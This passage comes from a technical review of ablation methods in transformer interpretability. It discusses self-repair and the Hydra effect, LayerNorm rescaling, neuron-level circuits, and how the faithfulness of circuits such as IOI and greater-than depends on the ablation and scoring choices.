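Under noise, the subject's last token matters more when the effect is measured by probability, and its middle tokens matter more when it is measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found that the last token also mattered more by probability with other window sizes and in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues claim that MLP layers retrieve facts at the subject's last token. They measured probability, which supports this claim more than logit difference would.

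The softmax may explain this too. On IOI, Zhang and Nanda measured an average probability for the right name of 0.03 after token replacement and 0.13 after noise. Suppose that restoring the MLP outputs raises the right name's logit by 1 at the middle tokens and by 2 at the last token, a ratio of 2. Starting from 0.03, the probability rises by 0.048 and 0.156, a ratio of 3.3. Starting from 0.13, it rises by 0.159 and 0.395, a ratio of 2.5. Both ratios are larger than the logit ratio, and the one for token replacement is the largest, which matches the direction of the differences in the table.

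Probability can also hide layers that work against the correct answer. Token replacement on IOI reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so a harmful component could lower it by at most another 0.03. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability, they therefore missed one of the two attention heads that push against the right name, but they found both with the logit difference. The same limit would hide the effect of an MLP layer that pushes against the answer, at any position. Zhang and Nanda generally advise against using probability.

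### Image tokens and text tokens in Gemma 4

The choice of position can matter far more than the number of positions. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, zeroed MLP outputs in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. This version has 48 layers and processes image patches as tokens in the same sequence as words. The model had to give the location of a marked liver lesion in CT scans. Lee scored it on 80 examples by the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, where lower is better. The intact model scored 0.653.

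| Tokens | MLP layers zeroed | Change in score | Examples that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 19 to 21 | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| Text | 19 to 21 | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| All | 19 to 21 | +0.696 | 80 of 80 |
| Image | 19 | +0.003 | 43 of 80 |
| Image | 20 | −0.058 | 22 of 80 |
| Image | 21 | −0.002 | 38 of 80 |
| Image | 4 to 6 | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| Image | 28 to 30 | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| Image | 40 to 42 | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |

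About 2,100 to 3,200 of the 2,400 to 3,600 tokens in each prompt were image tokens. Zeroing layers 19 to 21 at all the image tokens did little damage, while zeroing the same layers at the few hundred text tokens roughly doubled the loss. Overwriting the layers at every position would correctly show that they are essential, but not that nearly all of the damage comes from the text tokens.

Zeroing at each of the two kinds of token separately worsened the score by a total of 0.722, close to the 0.696 from zeroing at both together. The effects of individual layers at image tokens did not add up in this way. Zeroing the three layers one at a time improved the score by a total of 0.057, while zeroing them together worsened it by 0.044.

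That reversal is small. If an ablation had no systematic effect, it would make about 40 of the 80 examples worse (last column), with a standard deviation of 4 to 5. The joint ablation made 49 worse, only about two standard deviations above 40. Zeroing layer 20 alone made 22 worse, about four standard deviations below 40, so the improvement from zeroing that layer is the more reliable result.

Lee warns that the experiment covers one task and an untuned model, and doesn't show that these layers are unused in general. The untuned model also did poorly on this task, and fine-tuning roughly halved its loss. Ablation could improve such a model by removing an unhelpful bias. Lee tried only zero ablation, which may have hurt the model so much at text tokens partly because it removed a constant part of the layers' output that mean ablation would have kept.

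Single-layer results matter in practice when researchers use them to label layers. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) zeroed one MLP layer at a time in language models that answered yes-or-no questions about conversations. They called a layer "useful" if accuracy fell and "harmful" if it rose, then fine-tuned models to suppress the harmful layers. A similar rule based on the loss would label layer 20 of Gemma 4 harmful at image tokens, although removing it together with its neighbours made the predictions slightly worse.

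The rule has no margin for error, so one changed answer is enough to label a layer. The rule may also detect a shift in the model's bias towards one answer. On the hand-written set, Phi-3-mini, one of the models in the study, correctly answered 96.9% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 55.6% of those whose answer was "yes". If zeroing a layer made Phi-3-mini more likely to answer "yes" in general, the model's accuracy could rise even if the layer had nothing to do with understanding the conversation. Vashistha and colleagues also used a second method, patching the residual stream between original and altered conversations, but neither method tests combinations of MLP layers.

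### Individual neurons

An experimenter can also ablate part of a layer. Leaving out the constant bias, an MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

m(x) = h₁(x)w₁ + h₂(x)w₂ + … + hₙ(x)wₙ

Here hⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j, and wⱼ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Suppose three neurons in a layer change the logit difference on some prompts by +3, −2 and −1, compared with their average activations. Mean-ablating the whole layer then has no effect, because the changes cancel. Ablating only the first neuron lowers the logit difference by 3, and ablating only the second raises it by 2. A layer can therefore look irrelevant when ablated whole but contain a neuron that the model relies on heavily.

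The choice of units within the layer also matters. Ablating a single entry of the output vector m(x) changes a small part of what every neuron contributes, because each entry is a weighted sum over all the neurons.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two choices in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced each of the others with its average. They measured faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that remained, on a scale where 0 is the score with every unit ablated.

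Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. Those 200 are a tiny fraction of the total, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and Arora and colleagues counted each neuron separately at each position. The test is fairly narrow, with four sentence patterns and 40 held-out sentence pairs for each.

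Arora and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. This favours using individual neurons for particular purposes, while nothing comparable favours individual entries of the output. The choice between neurons and output entries makes no difference when one ablates the whole layer, because replacing all its neurons with their averages gives exactly the average output, which is ordinary mean ablation.

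They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using the instruction-tuned version of the model. They multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2, where 0 is zero ablation. Changing this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of 50 questions. They didn't ablate the whole layer, so it isn't clear whether layer-level ablation would have missed the neuron's role.

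For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons as important. They sorted 23 of these into six groups by apparent meaning. Changing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer, even though the method had selected those neurons. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the effect may have been too small to change which answer came first.

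### Estimating the importance of many units

Ablating every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs per prompt, so Arora and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how the score responds to very small changes in each activation. One method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the neuron's values on the original prompt and a matched prompt, then multiplies by the difference between those values. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes through the model. The other method, RelP, performed better and takes only one backward pass. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, so effects can be traced back through the layers as if the model were linear. Arora and colleagues used both methods only to select units, then ablated those units in the real model as the final test.

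That final test matters because gradients and ablations can disagree about the same layers. In Gemma 4, Lee found that the MLP outputs of layers 19 to 21 at image tokens contributed little to the predictions but strongly affected the gradients reaching earlier layers. The gradient typically grew 21-fold from layer 21 back to layer 11, but only about 7-fold when Lee blocked the gradient through these outputs, which left the predictions unchanged. On the prompt with the largest gradient, a single dark patch near the edge of a scan accounted for 54% of the gradient's squared norm at layer 11. Lee didn't calculate importance scores for components, but a score based on these gradients could rank an unimportant patch very highly.

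### Individual connections

A layer can also look different when one patches its connections separately. Suppose that MLP layer A sends its output to two later components, and we overwrite what each of them receives from A:

| What the two connections do | Cost of patching the first | Cost of patching the second | Cost of overwriting A everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have opposite effects | 2 | −2 | 0 |
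| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first case is the same cancellation as in the two-layer example that introduced path patching. In the second case, the layer matters although each connection seems unimportant, so an experimenter who removed every connection with a measured effect of 0 would cut the layer off completely.

What counts as one connection also matters. Arora and colleagues scored the connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, up to about 500,000 per prompt, by either total or direct effect, and kept only those with the largest scores. Scoring by direct effect worked better, and about 100,000 connections chosen that way preserved over 80% of the full model's performance.

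A likely reason is that total effects count the same route more than once. If neuron A influences neuron C only through neuron B, the connection from A to C has a high total effect, as do the connections from A to B and from B to C. The direct effect of A on C is zero, so scoring by direct effects leaves room in the circuit for connections that the model uses.

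## When later layers compensate for an ablated component

GPT-2 small still does well on indirect object identification (IOI) when any one of its MLP layers after the first is ablated. One possible reason is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing one. Self-repair can make the total effect of ablating a layer far smaller than the layer's direct effect.

### How a large contribution can score near zero

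Suppose MLP layer A adds a = 2 to the correct token's logit, and the contribution of a later layer B depends on a. Consider two possible versions of B:

B = −0.9a (erasure)

B = 1.8 − 0.9a (backup)

In the erasure case, B subtracts 1.8 in the intact model, so the two layers together add 0.2. Setting a to 0 also makes B's contribution 0, so the total falls from 0.2 to 0. In the backup case, B adds nothing while A is intact, so the total is 2. Setting a to 0 raises B's contribution to 1.8, so the total falls from 2 to 1.8.

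Both ablations have a measured effect of 0.2, although A's direct effect is 2. Under erasure, B cancels most of A's contribution even in the intact model, so 0.2 is a fair measure of A's net contribution. Under backup, A supplies the whole signal in the intact model, and the score is low only because the model has a substitute for A.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation layer by layer in *The Hydra Effect*, using Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind language model, and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. On each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

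One study scored every attention and MLP layer at the final token in two ways. It measured the direct effect by direct logit attribution, with the final normalisation held at its scale from the intact run. It measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts from the dataset and averaging the results. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two measures agreed well only in the late layers.

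To find out why, they recomputed the direct effects of all later layers after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the leading token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

The MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, several late MLP layers lowered the leading token's logit. When the ablation removed an attention layer that had been raising this logit, the MLP layers lowered it less, as in the erasure example above.

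McGrath and colleagues fitted a line over the whole dataset relating each attention layer's direct effect to the summed response of the later layers. At the middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit. The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance and nearly all of the response came from MLP layers. Past layer 13, the fitted response was always smaller than the loss, so compensation was incomplete on average. The early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, so this comparison can't measure compensation there.

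The fits are good evidence that MLP layers compensate for other components. But because they describe ablated attention layers, they don't show how much compensation occurs after an MLP layer is ablated.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small learned its backup behaviour from dropout. But Chinchilla 7B also compensates for ablated components and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

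### Rescaling and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the mechanisms behind the effect. They ablated single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, mostly on a million tokens of ordinary text, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

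They found repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel in these models, so no later layer could have responded. The cause was layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which divides the final residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because other components often write in similar directions. The new scale S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by it amplifies everything that remains:

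Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the intact logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. If the ratio were 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07, and a helpful head would look harmful. The same formula applies to the last MLP layer, whose output also goes straight into the final normalisation.

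Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Some raw percentages were extreme, so they set negative values to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. Setting negative values to 0% pushes the average up because it ignores the tokens on which rescaling made the loss worse.

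Some of the remaining repair came from individual MLP neurons. In the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the strongest compensating neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. On over 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The compensating neurons varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

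Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for these neurons, because small changes to the experiment could change it considerably. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed slightly after an ablation, in directions that mostly cancelled out.

For the same head, repair could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, so an average such as the 70% in Chinchilla can't correct the score on a single prompt. Rushing and Nanda argue that this matters less for finding circuits, because a few components are so much more important than the rest that partial repair seldom hides them. But repair can be complete on a narrow task, and circuit studies typically use narrow tasks.

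### Compensation in newer models

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes one. It argues that later components already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing.

They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on judging whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values towards those on a matched statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured the contributions of later units, many of them MLP neurons.

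The contributions of 68 of the 81 later units changed roughly in proportion to the shift, and 52 of these units worked against the main neurons. If a backup switched on only when the main signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. In the example at the start of this section, both versions of B follow such a line, with the same slope of −0.9 but different constants.

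The ratio of 52 opposing units to 16 reinforcing ones is unlikely to generalize, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and selected units whose outputs raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "false". They found the same pattern in the models before instruction tuning, so it arises in pretraining.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar opposition without ablating anything. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output partly reversed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors of the same width would typically be within about 0.016 of zero. The MLP layers did most of the reversing, opposing both the attention output just before them and the previous block's MLP output.

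When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a block's contribution up or down, the next block's opposition to it changed almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next block's output tended to point in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it. They caution that a model is never in this state in ordinary use.

They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Most ablation studies of MLP layers use GPT-2, so their importance scores may not carry over to newer model families, where the next layer responds more systematically.

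### How the replacement value changes the response

Ahmad and colleagues also offer a way to compare zero, mean and resample ablation. Let a be a neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the matched statement with the opposite truth value, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with v gives the neuron a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart:

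| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the matched statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. A later neuron that opposes the signal would appear to compensate on the true statement but oppose the signal more strongly on the false one. The three replacement values can therefore produce responses of different sizes and even opposite signs. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line rule fails beyond a dose of −1, so it can't predict exactly how large the response to zero ablation would be. A whole MLP layer is harder to describe this way because its output is a vector, and a replacement can remove the signal in one direction while reversing it in another.

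Rescaling also depends on the replacement value. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, the remaining contributions were amplified on 90.66% of tokens with resampling, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping to predict that token. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

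Rushing and Nanda suspect that much apparent self-repair may be a side effect of pushing the model off-distribution. This reasonably describes the rescaling, which needs no later layer to respond, but it fits the other compensation less well. McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation with values taken from real prompts, and the linear responses in the four newer models occurred within the normal range of activations.

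Evidence from a vision model supports the same conclusion. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations with random changes of the same size at the same position. Compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, so later layers weren't simply reacting to any large disturbance.

Rescaling also seems to matter less in some later experiments. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5% of the response they checked. The earlier 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, measured by replacing the head's output with values from unrelated text, so the two figures don't conflict. Swapping values between matched statements should change the length of the residual stream much less.

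### Ways to account for compensation

The simplest remedy is to measure the direct effect. Other options are to hold later components at their intact outputs, or to ablate the compensating components as well. In the example with layers A and B, these experiments give the following drops in the correct token's logit:

| Experiment | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its intact output | 2 | 2 |
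| Ablate B | −1.8 | 0 |
| Ablate A and B | 0.2 | 2 |

Holding B fixed while ablating A recovers A's direct effect of 2, but it can't distinguish erasure from backup. Ablating both layers can, because the joint effect is only 0.2 under erasure, where B was already cancelling most of A's contribution, and 2 under backup.

Measuring direct effects and freezing later layers both underestimate the importance of components that act mainly through other components, such as the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), restoring the original outputs of selected later MLP layers removed 64% to 87% of the effect of patching earlier attention layers in three recent models.

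Freezing only the LayerNorm scales is a milder step that removes the rescaling while letting later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda recommend either doing this or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing the scales assumes that the model doesn't use them to carry out its task, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* suggests that some neurons do.

That 2025 paper reports removing LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model with a small loss of accuracy, after which GPT-2's "confidence neurons" became inactive. An ablation with frozen LayerNorm scales would miss the contribution of an MLP neuron that works by changing the scale. Direct effects are exact in the models without LayerNorm, but they describe those modified models, not the original ones.

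Compensating components must be found before they can be ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Ablating the three main heads that copy the right name to the output lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the total loss was 0.85 instead of 0.28.

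To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup head ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking didn't depend on rescaling, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth with the LayerNorm scales frozen. The method no longer found the backups when Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, even though removing those sets did similar damage.

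Ranking components by how much their effects grow may work poorly for MLP layers, because late MLP layers seem to compensate largely through erasure. In the erasure case, ablating B changes the logit by 1.8 while A is present and by nothing once A is gone, so the ranking would put B near the bottom. A search for compensating layers should also check for components whose effects shrink.

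## Evaluating a circuit when its MLP layers are kept, ablated or ignored

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it at once. In GPT-2 small, this can mean overwriting more than 100 attention heads, along with any MLP layers outside the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains. It depends on the replacement values and on whether the MLP layers are treated as outside the circuit.

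### The faithfulness formula

Let m be a score such as the logit difference. Write m(M) for the full model's score, m(C) for the score after ablating everything outside the circuit C, and m(∅) for the score after ablating everything. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A circuit gets 0 if it performs the same as the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. Arora and colleagues used this scale for their neuron circuits. Other studies leave out the baseline m(∅), the fully ablated model's score, and report m(C)/m(M). The two measures agree only if m(∅) is zero or the circuit matches the full model.

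The choice of ablation changes both the numerator and the denominator, because m(∅) appears in each. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3 under each of three ablations:

| Replacement values | m(∅) | Without baseline | With baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts that favour neither answer | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Values from a prompt with the opposite answer | −4 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
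| Average that still leans towards the right answer | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the ablated components favor the wrong answer, so the circuit has to offset their effect to reach 3. In the last row, the replacement values alone produce half of the full model's score.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a circuit from earlier work on how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When they instead replaced its activations with those from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy fell to 0%, because the other athlete always played a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under this second ablation but did far better under mean ablation. The original work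 aimed to find where in the model the recall happens, not to find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

### What intact MLP layers contribute for free

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of Wang and colleagues retained 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, or about 3.1 out of 3.56. They left every MLP layer intact, so the 87% reflects the combined effect of 26 heads and 12 MLP layers.

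The intact MLP layers do work that the circuit diagram doesn't show. The first MLP layer still converts each token into the form that later layers read. The others still process what the circuit's heads write to the residual stream and pass the results to later heads and the logits. The model fails the task when MLP layers 1 to 11 are all missing, so their contribution must be substantial.

Treating the MLP layers as part of the path from one head to the next is a reasonable way to test which heads matter when the MLP layers are working, but it can't show that the heads are sufficient on their own.

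In a hypothetical model with a logit difference of 4, a set of heads scores 3.5 with the MLP layers intact and 0.4 with them ablated. If the fully ablated model scores 0, the heads have a faithfulness of 0.1 with the MLP layers ablated, but a study that left the MLP layers intact would report 0.875. Such a study needs a baseline with all the heads ablated and the MLP layers intact. If that baseline is 1, the faithfulness is (3.5 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.83.

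MLP layers outside a circuit can also contribute to its measured performance when researchers test it by denoising, which restores the circuit's clean outputs in the corrupted run. Miller and colleagues point out that the clean signal can then travel through connections outside the circuit. For example, a restored head might feed an MLP layer that the circuit omits, and that layer would compute a nearly normal output and pass it on. Ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

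### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues treated MLP layers as nodes from the start, and their circuit for greater-than looks very different from the IOI circuit. They took replacement values from the 01-input, the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. If the real start year is 1732, a component that normally favours endings above 32 will favour endings above 01 when it receives the 01-input, so it will also support the wrong endings from 02 to 32. Anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that a two-digit ending comes next, stays in place.

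They searched backwards from the logits, using 490 prompts. At each step, they gave one component the 01-input along selected paths and recorded the change in the probability difference. They patched the direct paths to the logits only at the last token, because no other position can affect the prediction directly. The main direct contributors were MLP layers 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9.

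The researchers then looked at what these MLP layers depend on. Layer 11 relied mostly on the three MLP layers before it, layer 10 relied on layers 8 and 9, and layer 9 relied on layer 8 and the head in layer 9. Layer 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8. All seven heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year, and their outputs strongly favour the start year itself as the next token. The preference for later years therefore has to come from the MLP layers.

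To separate the MLP layers' roles, they patched each layer's direct path to the logits and its paths through later MLP layers:

| MLP layer | Drop from patching the direct path | Drop from patching paths through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 has only a direct path. Its output favours roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which limits the event's predicted duration. Layer 8's output doesn't favour later years, which fits its mostly indirect effect. A study that measured only direct effects would have ranked layer 8 well below the others.

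Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving the model the 01-input everywhere except along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% in the full model. They report this as 89.5% of the original, though the rounded figures give 89.0%. The cutoff at the start year was slightly sharper than in the full model, at 8% compared with 6%. When they reversed the inputs, so that the circuit received the 01-input and the rest of the model received the real prompt, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

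These percentages don't account for the baseline m(∅), the score when the whole model receives the 01-input. The model would then predict endings soon after 01, which are wrong for most start years, so m(∅) should also be negative. Using −36.6% as a rough stand-in for m(∅) gives a faithfulness of (0.727 + 0.366)/(0.817 + 0.366), or about 0.92.

#### The early layers

This circuit also uses the outputs of some MLP layers that it doesn't include. Its seven heads received everything upstream of them from the real prompt, including the outputs of the early MLP layers at the start year. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues traced the heads' inputs back to the tokens and added MLP layers 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. This longer circuit, with eight MLP layers instead of four, reached 71.5%, or 98.3% of the shorter circuit's score.

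Even the longer circuit isn't complete, because the heads' queries (the part of a head's input that determines what it looks for) still came from the real prompt. The appendix also reports that MLP layer 2 doesn't rely on layer 1. This agrees with the positive interaction that *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found between the two layers, which suggests that they overlap rather than form a chain.

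#### How an MLP layer compares two years

Hanna and colleagues found that giving most of layer 10's 3,072 neurons the 01-input had almost no effect on the result. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of scores over the possible endings, and the cutoff has to change with the start year. The sum of the ten most important neurons roughly computes greater-than, and the sum of 100 or 200 does so more clearly.

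The list of important MLP layers also depends on the prompts. The shorter circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years, such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", it recovered only 67.8%. Adding MLP layer 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

If the greater-than study had left every MLP layer intact, as the IOI study did, its circuit diagram would have contained only the heads that copy the start year to the end of the sentence. The circuit would probably still have scored well, because the intact MLP layers would have compared the years without appearing in the diagram.

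### Seven studies and seven ways to score a circuit

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define a circuit evaluation. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. The IOI and greater-than evaluations differ on four of the six:

| Choice | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Components considered | Attention heads | Attention heads and MLP layers |
| What to overwrite | Whole outputs | Individual paths |
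| Replacement value | Mean | Value on the 01-input |
| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | All |
| Direction | Ablate in the clean run | Ablate in the clean run |
| What to ablate | Everything outside the circuit | Everything outside the circuit |

The two published scores measure different things. The 87% score includes the work of 12 MLP layers that were not tested, while the 89.5% score was measured with most MLP layers' direct contributions held at wrong values.

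Miller and colleagues then scored the same IOI circuit in several ways, using the share of the full model's logit difference that remained, with no baseline term. They found that:

- ablating connections (edges) gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole outputs (nodes);
- resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes;
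- ablating at every token position, and not only at those outside the circuit's specification, lowered the scores;
- the score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating nodes. The test that best matches their description ablates connections and takes position into account. Its median score was well above 100%, so the ablated model typically preferred the right name more strongly than the intact model did. The ablation may have removed components that push against the right name, or it may have changed the scale of the final residual stream.

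The squared-error calculation in the section on replacement values partly explains the effect of the number of prompts. Replacing an output with its average over n randomly drawn prompts gives an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² is the output's variance. Resample ablation is the case n = 1, with an error of 2σ². With seven prompts per template, roughly the number in the original IOI study, the error is 1.14σ², and with 100 it is 1.01σ². The calculation therefore predicts the direction of both results, but not their size, because in a purely linear model these errors would cancel in the average logit difference.

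#### Averages over prompts

The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller and colleagues computed the ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios, which gave a substantially higher result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.05, or 98%. The individual ratios are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%.

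Some prompts in the IOI data had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit with a good average can still fit many individual prompts poorly. Scores were consistently higher for prompts in which the repeated name came first.

None of these comparisons isolates the MLP layers, but the comparison of node-level and connection-level ablation involves them indirectly. An experimenter who ablates connections between heads has to decide whether to treat the paths through MLP layers as part of those connections or count them separately. This decision doesn't arise when ablating whole heads.

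### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts isn't enough to define a best circuit, and that the ablation partly determines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so they know its algorithm exactly. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". It uses the MLP layer in its first block and the attention head in its second.

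One connection runs from the input directly to that head. The model uses only the token positions it carries, which are the same for every prompt. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the circuit doesn't need the connection, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit must include the connection. An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and tested three search algorithms that use or approximate resample ablation, none of which recovered it completely. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer and made all three algorithms work on connections, each recovered it perfectly.

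They apply the same idea to IOI. They think someone should use zero ablation to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next in the circuit, and mean ablation to take this for granted.

Their general point is convincing, but zero ablation isn't the only way to include that mechanism. Replacing each layer's output with its mean over ordinary web text would also include it, while keeping the constant part of the output. A circuit found with zero ablation may contain an MLP layer only because later layers depend on that constant.

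### Circuits found with one ablation and tested with another

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* how the choice of ablation can affect a comparison between circuits. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four bands based on how often they occur in the models' training data, and also used a control set that mixed the bands.

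The researchers found circuits with ACDC. This algorithm goes through a model's connections one at a time and removes each one whose resample ablation changes the predictions by less than a threshold. Three repetitions for each model and word set gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words contained somewhat different connections, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models really process the two kinds of word differently.

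They took the connections that all five word sets shared and added those that only one band's circuit contained. If those extra connections were specialised, they should raise accuracy more on their own band than on the others. The table gives the size of this advantage in accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1), calculated from the reported gains:

| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
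| Pythia-160M | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

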